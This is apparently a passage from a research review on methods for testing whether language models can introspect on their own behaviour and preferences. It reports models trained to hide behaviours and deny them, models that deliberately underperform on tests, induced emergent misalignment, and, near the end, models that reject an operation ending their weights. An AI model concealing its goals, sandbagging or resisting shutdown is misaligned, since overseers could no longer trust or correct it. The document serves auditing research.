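However, the regression can miss a model's access to its own probabilities. Suppose that A's statements correlate with its own probabilities at 0.8 and draw on nothing else. If B's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.9, A's statements should correlate with B's probabilities at about 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model with a similarity of 0.5, the figure would be 0.40. The fit falls in proportion to similarity, and A lies on the same line as the other models, so b₂ would be zero despite A's access. Such access would still produce a large difference between A and unrelated models. That difference was only 0.03, so the negative result holds.

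Song and colleagues' result still covers only one kind of knowledge, in models that weren't trained to predict themselves. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's statements and its own probabilities, so the statements contained little information about any model's probabilities. Only one family, OLMo-2, had versions with different seeds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give a positive result. They suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they fine-tuned their models and controlled for similarity only by giving both models the same training data.

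The two studies are therefore compatible. Lindsey interprets them together as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts it has learned to represent text with. On this reading, the access is privileged in some way, but neither study shows that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. This reading seems right for the second letter of "Fuji". However, the role of learned abstractions is an interpretation, and the next study suggests that closely related models share many of them.

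### Choosing the second model

The outsider's similarity to the model being tested can matter more than its capability, although a win over a more capable outsider looks more impressive. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model receives a pattern as part of its input and has to say what kind of text produces it, for example "city names". The first column of scores measures agreement with reference descriptions of such patterns. The second measures how well the descriptions predict activity when the input is a complete set of activations from one layer, a kind of input not included in the training. Both scores are out of 100.

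| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Single patterns | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The earlier version of Llama did as well as the target itself, so the results are weaker evidence of privileged access than they would have seemed with Qwen as the only outsider. The much larger relative did worse, but it also had to translate the patterns into its own format, and its scores were far lower when that translation started from scratch. Li and colleagues describe the results as privileged access, but the table is better explained by their other conclusion, that a model's success depends on how similar its activations are to the target's.

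They also found a large gap on a task closer to ordinary self-report. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. Qwen predicted the result exactly 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 58.1% of the time. They did not train a close relative of Qwen on this task, so similarity could again account for some or all of the difference. Similarity could also account for some or all of Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models, because the other models always came from a different family.

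The advantage was also absent on a wider range of questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts and test what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit to the prompt would change what the model does.

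They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and on the same number about each other. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation and the question, roughly matched or slightly outperformed all four trained models. The trained models had therefore probably learned to use mostly information that was visible in the text.

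Karvonen and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models as Li and colleagues, and are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use any private signal, and this first step takes longer on varied questions. If so, a self-advantage should emerge with more training data, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test.

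A researcher should use at least two outside models. One should be as capable as the target, and the experiment should be repeated with their roles swapped. The other should be as similar to the target as possible, ideally a sister model that differs only in its random seed. Few developers release sister models, so researchers often have to use an earlier version of the target, or the target before its assistant training. Each outside model should be trained on the same examples as the target, and then on more until its accuracy stops rising.

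The comparison model can also be too similar to the target. An exact copy would predict the target as well as the target predicts itself, by simulating itself, even if the target had excellent access to its own states. A closely related model is therefore informative only on questions where the two behave differently. If each model's predictions follow its own behaviour on those questions, their general similarity can't explain the predictions.

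### Questions on which the models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. The paper tests whether a model's activations contain information that other models' activations lack about whether its answer will be correct. The tests used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

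For each target, the researchers recorded the activations of all three models as they read a question, before any answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activations to predict whether the target would answer correctly, so the models did not have to report anything. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a question the target gets right above one the target gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

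On the full test sets, the probes trained on the target model's own activations had no consistent advantage over those trained on another model's. For factual questions, probes trained on Gemma's activations predicted Gemma better than probes trained on the other models' activations did. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just contain more information about which questions are hard.

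The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe that detected only whether Gemma would be right would therefore also do well at predicting Llama. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They measured the target's advantage as the share of the outsider's remaining error that it removed:

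(own AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC)

On factual questions, the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths problems they had no advantage. This difference makes sense if success on a factual question depends on whether a particular model has memorised the fact, while success on a maths problem depends mainly on how hard the problem is. The factual advantage was also absent in the models' early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory.

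The advantage is small. With a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, among the outsiders, the three original models' AUC advantage on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 and was no longer significant in two of the nine combinations. Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. On most questions, a sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will be right also helps predict that Llama will be right, but on the questions where they disagree, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. The gap therefore shows that activations contain some information specific to one model, but it probably overstates how much better the target's own activations predict whether it will be right.

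A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test self-reports in the same way, researchers would have to ask both models whether the target will answer correctly and score only the questions on which the two models' results differ. On factual questions, the target could then have an advantage that would not show up on the full test set.

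## Giving the model a new behaviour that no text describes

Comparisons between models depend on how much the models happen to differ. Researchers can instead create a difference. They choose a behaviour at random, fine-tune the target model on examples of it, and ask the model to describe it. If the examples never state the behaviour, the right description appears neither in general writing about AI nor in anything the developer wrote, so a model that relies on generic knowledge should do no better than chance.

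The method grew out of work on broad tendencies. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and found that they could report the tendency they had acquired. But a model needs very little information to report "I take risks". Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got models to give such reports by adding a single fixed pattern to their activations, so one overall shift towards risk could be enough to produce the report. Plunkett and colleagues instead taught models preferences with many independent parts, which a single shift could not describe.

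### A hundred invented shoppers

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, using names such as Macbeth and Jason Bourne. Each one made a single kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each character's two options always differed in the same five attributes. The researchers gave the character a random attribute weight between −100 and +100 for each of the five. An attribute weight is how much the character likes or dislikes having more of that attribute (it is unrelated to the weights inside the model). A character with −100 for ceiling height strongly prefers low ceilings.

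The character gives each option a score and picks the higher one:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the attribute weight, and x is the option's value on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). The table shows the calculation for one choice, using invented numbers.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Adds to A's score | Condo B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
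| Floor area | −60 | 0.80 | −48 | 0.20 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | +20 | 0.50 | +10 | 0.25 | +5 |
| Walkability | −10 | 0.90 | −9 | 0.40 | −4 |
| Natural light | +80 | 0.30 | +24 | 0.70 | +56 |
| Quiet | +40 | 0.50 | +20 | 0.60 | +24 |
| Total | | | −3 | | +69 |

Macbeth picks B, although many buyers would prefer the larger and more walkable A. The training example contains the two descriptions in ordinary units, such as square feet, and the answer "B", but none of the attribute weights or scores. Many other sets of weights would also favour B, so one choice reveals little about Macbeth's weights. Each character therefore made 50 choices, and Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000 examples.

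Next they measured what each model had learned. The model made 50 new choices for each character, each in a new conversation, and a logistic regression estimated the attribute weights behind them. This method finds the values of b that best fit the choices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅)))

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses A. For each attribute, d is A's value minus B's. In the example, d is 0.60 for floor area. The values b₁ to b₅ are the learned weights, and b₀ accounts for any tendency to favour one letter.

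Finally, Plunkett and colleagues asked for the self-reports in separate conversations. They again told the model to imagine being Macbeth and showed it two condos, but they asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and told it not to give its decision. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
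| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports and its learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Unmodified model's reports and the fine-tuned model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The fine-tuned models' reports contain information about their preferences but are far from complete. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. Some of the rest is measurement error, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

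The unmodified models could draw only on common sense about condos and vacuum systems, and their reports barely matched the learned weights. GPT-4o's 0.10 is slightly above zero (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), perhaps because the fine-tuned model kept a little of its original preferences.

This is good evidence that the reports describe the new preferences and do not come from generic knowledge. It doesn't establish privileged access as Binder and colleagues define it, because a second model with the same training data might report the same preferences. Anyone with the 5,000 examples could also estimate the attribute weights by regression. Singh and colleagues say the study has strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the models may be reporting stored knowledge rather than monitoring their choices as they make them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training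 may have produced accurate reports as a side effect.

### Scoring against what the model learned

Researchers should compare the reports with the learned weights, not the target weights, because fine-tuning rarely reproduces the targets exactly. Suppose the target for floor area is −60, but the model keeps some of its earlier preference for space and chooses as though the weight were −20. A report of −20 is then correct, and a report of −60 would describe the training data rather than the model. If GPT-4o had reported every target weight exactly, its reports would have correlated with its behaviour at only 0.84.

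When a model learns its new preferences imperfectly, common sense can also help predict its behaviour again. The more of its original preferences the model keeps, the better an ordinary guess will fit. Plunkett and colleagues therefore also compared the unmodified models' reports with the learned weights. The target weights were random, so a comparison with them would have come out near zero even if common sense explained part of the fine-tuned models' success.

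Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem when they fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and that behaviour changed. They conclude that scoring self-reports against the training data overstates self-knowledge, and that researchers should measure the behaviour again after fine-tuning. Even then, more accurate self-reports don't necessarily show more self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, the evaluation of bias between applicants, self-reports became more accurate after fine-tuning, but so did predictions based on other models' average behaviour. Fine-tuning had made the models' behaviour more typical, so generic answers would also have become more accurate.

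### A rule that the model follows but does not report

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, also taught a model a new behaviour through examples, but the model did not learn to report it. The rule was to cook without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Llama-3.1-8B first wrote recipes for 900 dishes. Agarwal then replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes, which never mentioned a rule. Agarwal trained another version with a reward that increased with each of the five ingredients a recipe left out.

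Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Question, in short | What counts | Unmodified | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you put in this dish? | Names none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a chef typically use? | Names at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
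| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which? | Names at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The unmodified model had no ingredient rule to report, so its 0.48 must come from guesses about what a cook might avoid, and butter and sugar are easy guesses. When the last question falsely stated that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, it named a banned one for 65% of dishes. The trained models did worse than this guessing, at 0.16, and gave no sign of knowing their rule. Agarwal describes the fall as the loss of an ability that the unmodified model already had, but the trained models had not lost any self-knowledge.

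Another result from the same study shows that the score has little to do with self-knowledge. Agarwal rewarded a model for leaving the ingredients out when the question was about itself and for including them when it was about a chef. The model included them almost everywhere and followed the rule for only 3% of dishes. Yet it named 0.76 of the five as ingredients it would avoid, more than any other version.

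The maximum score is also below five for many dishes. The question is about what a traditional chef would use in the particular dish, so even perfect knowledge of its rule would give a model no reason to mention soy sauce for a Scandinavian salmon recipe.

### What may explain the difference

Agarwal suggests that the model learned to suppress certain words rather than to follow a rule about its own cooking. This fits the answers about chefs, where the banned ingredients also became much rarer. A model has to write "garlic" to report that it avoids garlic, and the training had made that word less probable. Plunkett and colleagues' models did not have this problem because the prompt listed the attributes, the models only had to put a number next to each, and the training had not made any of the names less probable.

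The behaviours also differ in how many distinctions the model has to learn. A model can follow one rule about five ingredients by making five words less probable in every context. A model that chooses for 100 characters has to connect Macbeth with one set of preferences and Jason Bourne with another. It may be able to use the same connections when it reports on those preferences.

An open question is probably harder to answer than a request for five ratings. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have odd habits, then asked them questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights named their habit less than 10% of the time. After further training on how to report habits, the largest of these models named new ones 77% of the time. The models therefore probably had at least some of the information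 before the extra training, although that training also led them to claim habits they didn't have.

Model size may also explain why a Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed to report its rule. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and learned weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their behaviour, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

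Size may matter partly because of where in the network training stores the preferences. A 14-billion-weight model reported its preferences poorly when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They speculate that a model can put preferences into words only if the information is available early enough for later layers to use.

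Agarwal also tested whether the model lacked examples of how to describe its rule. Adding 20 questions with answers that named all five banned ingredients left the main reporting score at 0.16. But on the question that mentions training, the share of answers naming a banned ingredient rose from 19% to 43%, so the wording of the question matters. Twenty examples may have been too few to outweigh 900 recipes.

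Agarwal argues that the model could still access its rule, because it did well when asked directly which ingredients it would use. Its answers matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often each ingredient appears. This is weak evidence, since listing the ingredients for a dish is nearly the same task as writing the recipe. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The model trained on recipes left out all five ingredients, including garlic, in about 94% of its recipes, but garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in this test, which looks more like the unmodified model's rate.

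These explanations could all be partly right, and the two studies differ in too many ways to separate them. A useful test would be to give Agarwal's model a list of ingredients, including the banned ones, and ask it to rate how likely it is to use each. The model could then report the rule without writing any of the words its training had discouraged.

### Choosing and teaching the behaviour

A researcher has to decide whether the behaviour should be random or merely unusual. Shenoy and colleagues trained models to have habits such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation and always buying the cheapest home. Few models would guess the tidal pools, but a model that has to name some habit could easily guess that it prefers cheap options. Random attribute weights avoid this problem because guesses have an expected correlation of zero with the targets. For an unusual habit, the researcher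 has to estimate how often guessing works by asking the unmodified model and preferably also models trained on other habits.

Unusual habits make the test more realistic because they are closer to what an auditor looks for. A researcher can keep some of that realism by choosing the habit's direction at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a model learns to buy the cheapest home or the most expensive one.

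The examples must show the behaviour without naming it. This was easy for Plunkett and colleagues, because each answer was a single letter. Longer answers are more likely to name the behaviour, especially if researchers produce them by instructing a model to behave a certain way, because the model may mention the instruction. For rules such as buying the cheapest home, Shenoy and colleagues had a second model rewrite the answers to remove explicit mentions of the rule while keeping the choice and the reasoning. For habits that appeared in only a few examples, they discarded answers that mentioned the habit. Neither method removes every clue, since an answer that compares homes only by price still makes the rule fairly obvious.

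Researchers can teach a model preferences that belong to fictional characters or to the model itself. With characters, one model can learn 100 sets of preferences in a single round of training, which gives researchers 500 attribute weights to score. Using characters also avoids conflict with earlier training, since companies often train assistants to deny having preferences. But a report about what Macbeth wants is less clearly a self-report than "I prefer small condos", because the model might have learned it as a fact about a character. The characters don't seem to be essential, since follow-up experiments in which the models made choices of their own gave similar results.

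Researchers also need several training runs, with different random seeds and preferably different settings. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings across two sizes of Gemma-4. In each run where the model learned the choices well, the correlation between reports and behaviour was either at least 0.8 or at most 0.3. Researchers who did only one run could have concluded either that the method works or that it fails. Plunkett and colleagues' intervals appear to describe one fine-tuned copy of each model, so they don't show how much a second copy would differ.

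Before interpreting a failure to report, researchers must check that the model learned the behaviour. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' models never showed the rare habit they were supposed to have learned, so they would be right to deny having it. Researchers should test the behaviour on new prompts and set a minimum score in advance. For example, Atkinson and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.9 between target and learned weights when they compared good and bad reporters.

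A model that has learned the behaviour may need more training before it can report it, as Atkinson and colleagues' largest Qwen3 model did. It is safer to collect reports at several points during training, including some time after the behaviour has stopped improving.

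## Changing the behaviour again and checking whether the report follows

A model that correctly describes a newly learned behaviour may have picked up a fixed description during training. To find out, researchers can run a behaviour-shift test, in which they change the behaviour again without teaching the model how to describe the change, then repeat the questions. If the model's report depends on its current behaviour, the report should change to match, whereas a fixed description will stay the same and become wrong.

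For this test, researchers must measure the behaviour before and after the change. They then score the same reports against both the old behaviour and the new.

### A thousand answers from another model

Binder and colleagues ran this test on the version of GPT-4o they had already trained to predict its own short answers. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary tasks, such as continuing a list of countries. They chose another model's answers over random ones so that the new behaviour would still make sense. None of these examples asked GPT-4o to predict itself. They then gave it new tasks, recorded its answers, and asked it in separate conversations about properties of those answers.

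Suppose GPT-4o used to continue the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". If it predicts that the second letter of its answer would be "h", the prediction matches its new behaviour, while "o" matches the old. On tasks where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

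The comparison leaves out tasks where the behaviour stayed the same because they can't separate the two possibilities. If the model says "Somalia" both before and after, "o" is right either way. Including these tasks would add the same number of correct predictions to both scores and reduce the percentage gap between them. If only three in ten answers had changed, for instance, the gap of 13.7 percentage points would shrink to about 4. The property in the question also has to change, so an answer that moves from "Mongolia" to "Portugal" can't be used for a question about the second letter, which is "o" in both.

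The new behaviour might also have been easier to predict, since fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied. So Binder and colleagues selected test items for which always guessing the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. The predictions still fitted the new behaviour better. Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence of introspection because it relies on the assumption that a second model trained on the same 1,000 answers would not have changed in the same way on new tasks.

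A failure would have been harder to interpret. When Binder and colleagues used more than 1,000 examples, the models lost their ability to predict themselves. Such a model would fail the test because it could no longer do the prediction task, even if it still had access to its current behaviour. Its predictions on the tasks where behaviour stayed the same show whether it can still predict itself at all.

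### Making a model harmful and then safe again

A model can predict a letter by working out its answer afresh, so it has no stored description to update. A judgement about its general character may work differently. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested such judgements using emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

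Researchers fine-tuned one copy each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another copy of each on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then realigned these models by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code.

To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. Each model responded ten times to each prompt, and only the response that GPT-4.1 judged most harmful counted. For the self-ratings, the models judged themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. There were four kinds of question:

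- choosing one of the two words
- giving a number from 0 to 10
- rating how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described them
- answering an unrelated question after reading a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French" and "Harmful agents always answer in German"

The table gives both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Each cell lists the scores for the original model, the model after the bad examples, and the model after realignment.

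| Training data and model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.69 → 0.06 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.67 → 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.65 → 0.14 |
| Code, full | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.51 → 0.14 |
| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.35 → 0.23 |

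On average, the trivia models' self-ratings rose from 0.04 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.15, while the code models' rose from 0.04 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.22. Across all 15 models, Vaugrante and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-rating. The three original models raise this figure because they score low on both. Among the other twelve, the correlation calculated from the table is about 0.65.

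The full-size models fit the expected pattern well, but the smaller ones do not. Realignment left the mini and nano trivia models nearly as harmful as before, yet their self-ratings fell by 0.41 and 0.51. The mini code model became much less harmful, but its self-rating did not change. Some of the mismatch may come from measuring harmfulness by only the worst of ten responses, since a model that gives one harmful response in ten could accurately rate itself as mostly harmless.

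Another, simpler explanation for the trivia results is that the models had learned to answer questions wrongly, including questions about themselves. GPT-4.1 normally describes itself as honest, so a version trained to give wrong answers would call itself dishonest. Once retrained to answer correctly, it would call itself honest again, even if it still gave harmful advice. Researchers could check this by asking the same models to rate something else, such as a typical nurse. If the models also call nurses dishonest, their self-ratings are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

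Training on insecure code does not teach a model to answer questions wrongly, so the code models avoid this problem. But their self-ratings shifted less, and the scoring may have produced part of the shift. The code models often replied with code or other irrelevant text, and unclear answers counted as 0.5 in two of the four question types. A model that began near zero and then started answering at random would move towards 0.5 without describing itself.

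### The moving-target problem

Training a model to describe itself can also unintentionally change its behaviour. If a model is fine-tuned to report that it answers "yes" 60% of the time, but the fine-tuning lowers that rate to 45%, its report is wrong.

This is why Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour again in the four models they had trained on their own "yes" rates. They tested each model on its acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it claims a behaviour when the claim requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no". Gemma-4-31B's behaviour had barely changed, so its predictions correlated about equally well with its old and new behaviour (0.94 and 0.95). For Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, the two correlations were 0.74 and 0.93.

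Measuring the behaviour again corrects the score, but the model's description is still out of date. To update the description, a developer could measure the fine-tuned model, train the original model on the new record, and repeat. If the behaviour stops changing between rounds, the record matches the behaviour and the process has reached a fixed point. Gemma almost reached one after a single round, but a model like Llama might not.

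Fine-tuning had also made some models' behaviour more typical, so Blandfort and Pawar subtracted the improvement in predictions based on other models' average behaviour:

self-specific gain = gain in the self-report's correlation − gain in the other models' correlation

On DiscrimEval, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41 and the other models' average improved by 0.12, a difference of 0.29. For Llama, the corresponding improvements were 0.22 and 0.13, a difference of 0.09. The improvements did not extend consistently to the other evaluations.

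They also trained models on 30,000 questions about properties of single answers, like those of Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its reports about its general tendencies and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model that passes a behaviour-shift test on the second letter of its answers may therefore still fail one on how often it gives in to users.

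### Training models to report what changed

Researchers can also train a model to report changes. Shenoy and colleagues do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. They made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, and trained a single adapter to make every copy name its own habit. All the copies get the same adapter and the same questions, so when two copies correctly name different habits, the difference must come from the copies' own weights.

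The important test is on models that the adapter was not trained on. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, that they were trained not to admit. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least some of the time. An AI agent that could use the adapter and make ten guesses about each model found the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

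The ability to report new habits varies by habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a Qwen3-14B version of the adapter on seven hidden behaviours. The adapter reliably revealed a habit of inserting French phrases, but never a habit of switching to French altogether. When tested on the full switch to French, at least 99% of the responses confidently described a different habit.

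Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. They run the model on this data and on neutral text, and take the difference in average activations as a pattern representing what the model learned. They then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model completes general statements about itself, such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that". The training also discourages the model from acting out the behaviour, so that a model trained to switch to French reports this instead of replying in French.

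They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. The success rate averaged 66% across the seven behaviours and a control model with no hidden behaviour, compared with 39% for the shared adapter. Invented habits appeared in 29% of all responses, down from 59%. Even correct reports often included a made-up condition for triggering the behaviour.

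This method uses the training data, so the adapter might only be summarising it. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at five points as it learned to answer in French whenever a code word appeared. They trained a new adapter for each version, then compared the reports with how much more French the model used with the code word than without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, this difference was 0.00 after 10 training steps and 0.26 after 100, and those two adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions. From step 120 onwards, the difference was at least 0.70 and the success rate was above 50%.

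The data was the same throughout, so it can't explain the jump alone. But each adapter learned from the activations of its own saved version of the model, and those activations probably carried a clearer trace of the behaviour once the model had learned it. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the reports follow what the model has learned, though only for one behaviour and one training run. It does not show that the model could have given these reports without the adapter.

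### Changes that nobody planted

Auditors often want to know about unintended side effects of fine-tuning. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The people who made these versions were not necessarily trying to change the models' safety.

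They tested the models on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. For each category,

safety shift = fine-tuned model's average score − original model's average score

A positive shift means the model became riskier. The researchers then trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They held out about a tenth of the models and four of the categories for testing. No uploader's models appeared in both the training and test sets, because models from the same uploader are often closely related.

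They compared a standard adapter with a new design that takes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer from training | 65 / 54 | 44 / 45 | 48 / 51 |
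| Asking the fine-tuned model, with no adapter | 13 / 29 | 27 / 23 | 22 / 32 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66 / 51 | 65 / 65 | 45 / 47 |
| Standard adapter | 72 / 53 | 62 / 61 | 47 / 44 |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 73 / 61 | 67 / 61 | 56 / 52 |

Without an adapter, the models were less accurate than a rule of always giving the most common answer. With new models and new categories, the standard adapter did not beat this rule, and the new design clearly beat it only for Qwen. But accuracy is a harsh measure when one answer is so common. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the standard adapter got 34 for Qwen and 37 for Gemma, while the rule got about 22 for each.

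The probe did about as well as the standard adapter. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for trained reporters. But unlike the probe, an adapter can make a model describe the change in words. These longer descriptions matched reference reports better than those of the untrained models, although they were less accurate for new categories.

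### What a trained reporter shows about the original model

When an adapter produces a correct report, the model must contain information about its behaviour that the adapter can help put into words. But the original model may not be able to use that information to describe itself. Similarly, a probe that can read a model's activations doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge. The evidence for self-knowledge is even weaker with the adapter that has separate inputs, because it is given the effect of the fine-tuning directly.

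An adapter also learns to report what fine-tuning added to a particular starting model, so it may miss behaviour that the starting model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the responses named it. When the starting model already had the behaviour, 8% and 10% did. Without an adapter, none did. The adapter can therefore reveal older behaviour, but its failure to report a behaviour isn't evidence that the behaviour is absent.

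Adapters can also produce reports of a behaviour in models that don't have it, so an auditor needs to know how often this happens. Shenoy and colleagues tried theirs on two models that deliberately underperform on certain tests, and 33% of the responses described behaviour of this kind. For similar models that don't underperform, the figure was 16%.

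## Ruling out a report that training produced alongside the behaviour

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on risky choices, and it then takes more risks and calls itself a risk-taker. When they fine-tune it again on cautious choices, it calls itself cautious. The model can't be repeating one fixed description, because its reports changed with its behaviour. But each round of training may have changed the behaviour and the description separately. This would be causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces a correct self-report without acting through the state being reported.

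The argument that this is a general problem has four steps:

1. A report is grounded only if the model gives it because it is in the state described.
2. To show this, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too.
3. They have no way of changing that state and nothing else. Fine-tuning on risky choices adjusts weights that may also affect what the model writes about itself.
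4. A report that changes correctly may therefore depend on the training without depending on the state.

If the report is grounded, training gives the model a preference for risk, and that preference causes it to say "I take risks". If the report was instead trained in alongside the preference, training produces each of them separately. Either way, the trained model takes risks and says so. The two cases would differ only if the preference were removed and everything else stayed the same. A grounded report would then change, but a model that had learned the description separately would still call itself a risk-taker.

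The same problem remains if researchers change the prompt instead of the weights. A hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without the influence causing the mention.

Ordinary assistant training can also shape reports without involving the states they describe. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses preference training, in which people compare two replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These people see only the text, so if they prefer replies in which the model denies having inner states, it will learn to deny them whether or not it has them. The model's reports might still depend on its states, but this training is no evidence that they do.

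Teaching a model a description of itself can even change its behaviour to fit that description. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports training five models on statements about what they are, with no mention of preferences, intentions or actions. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights.

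### Why the route matters

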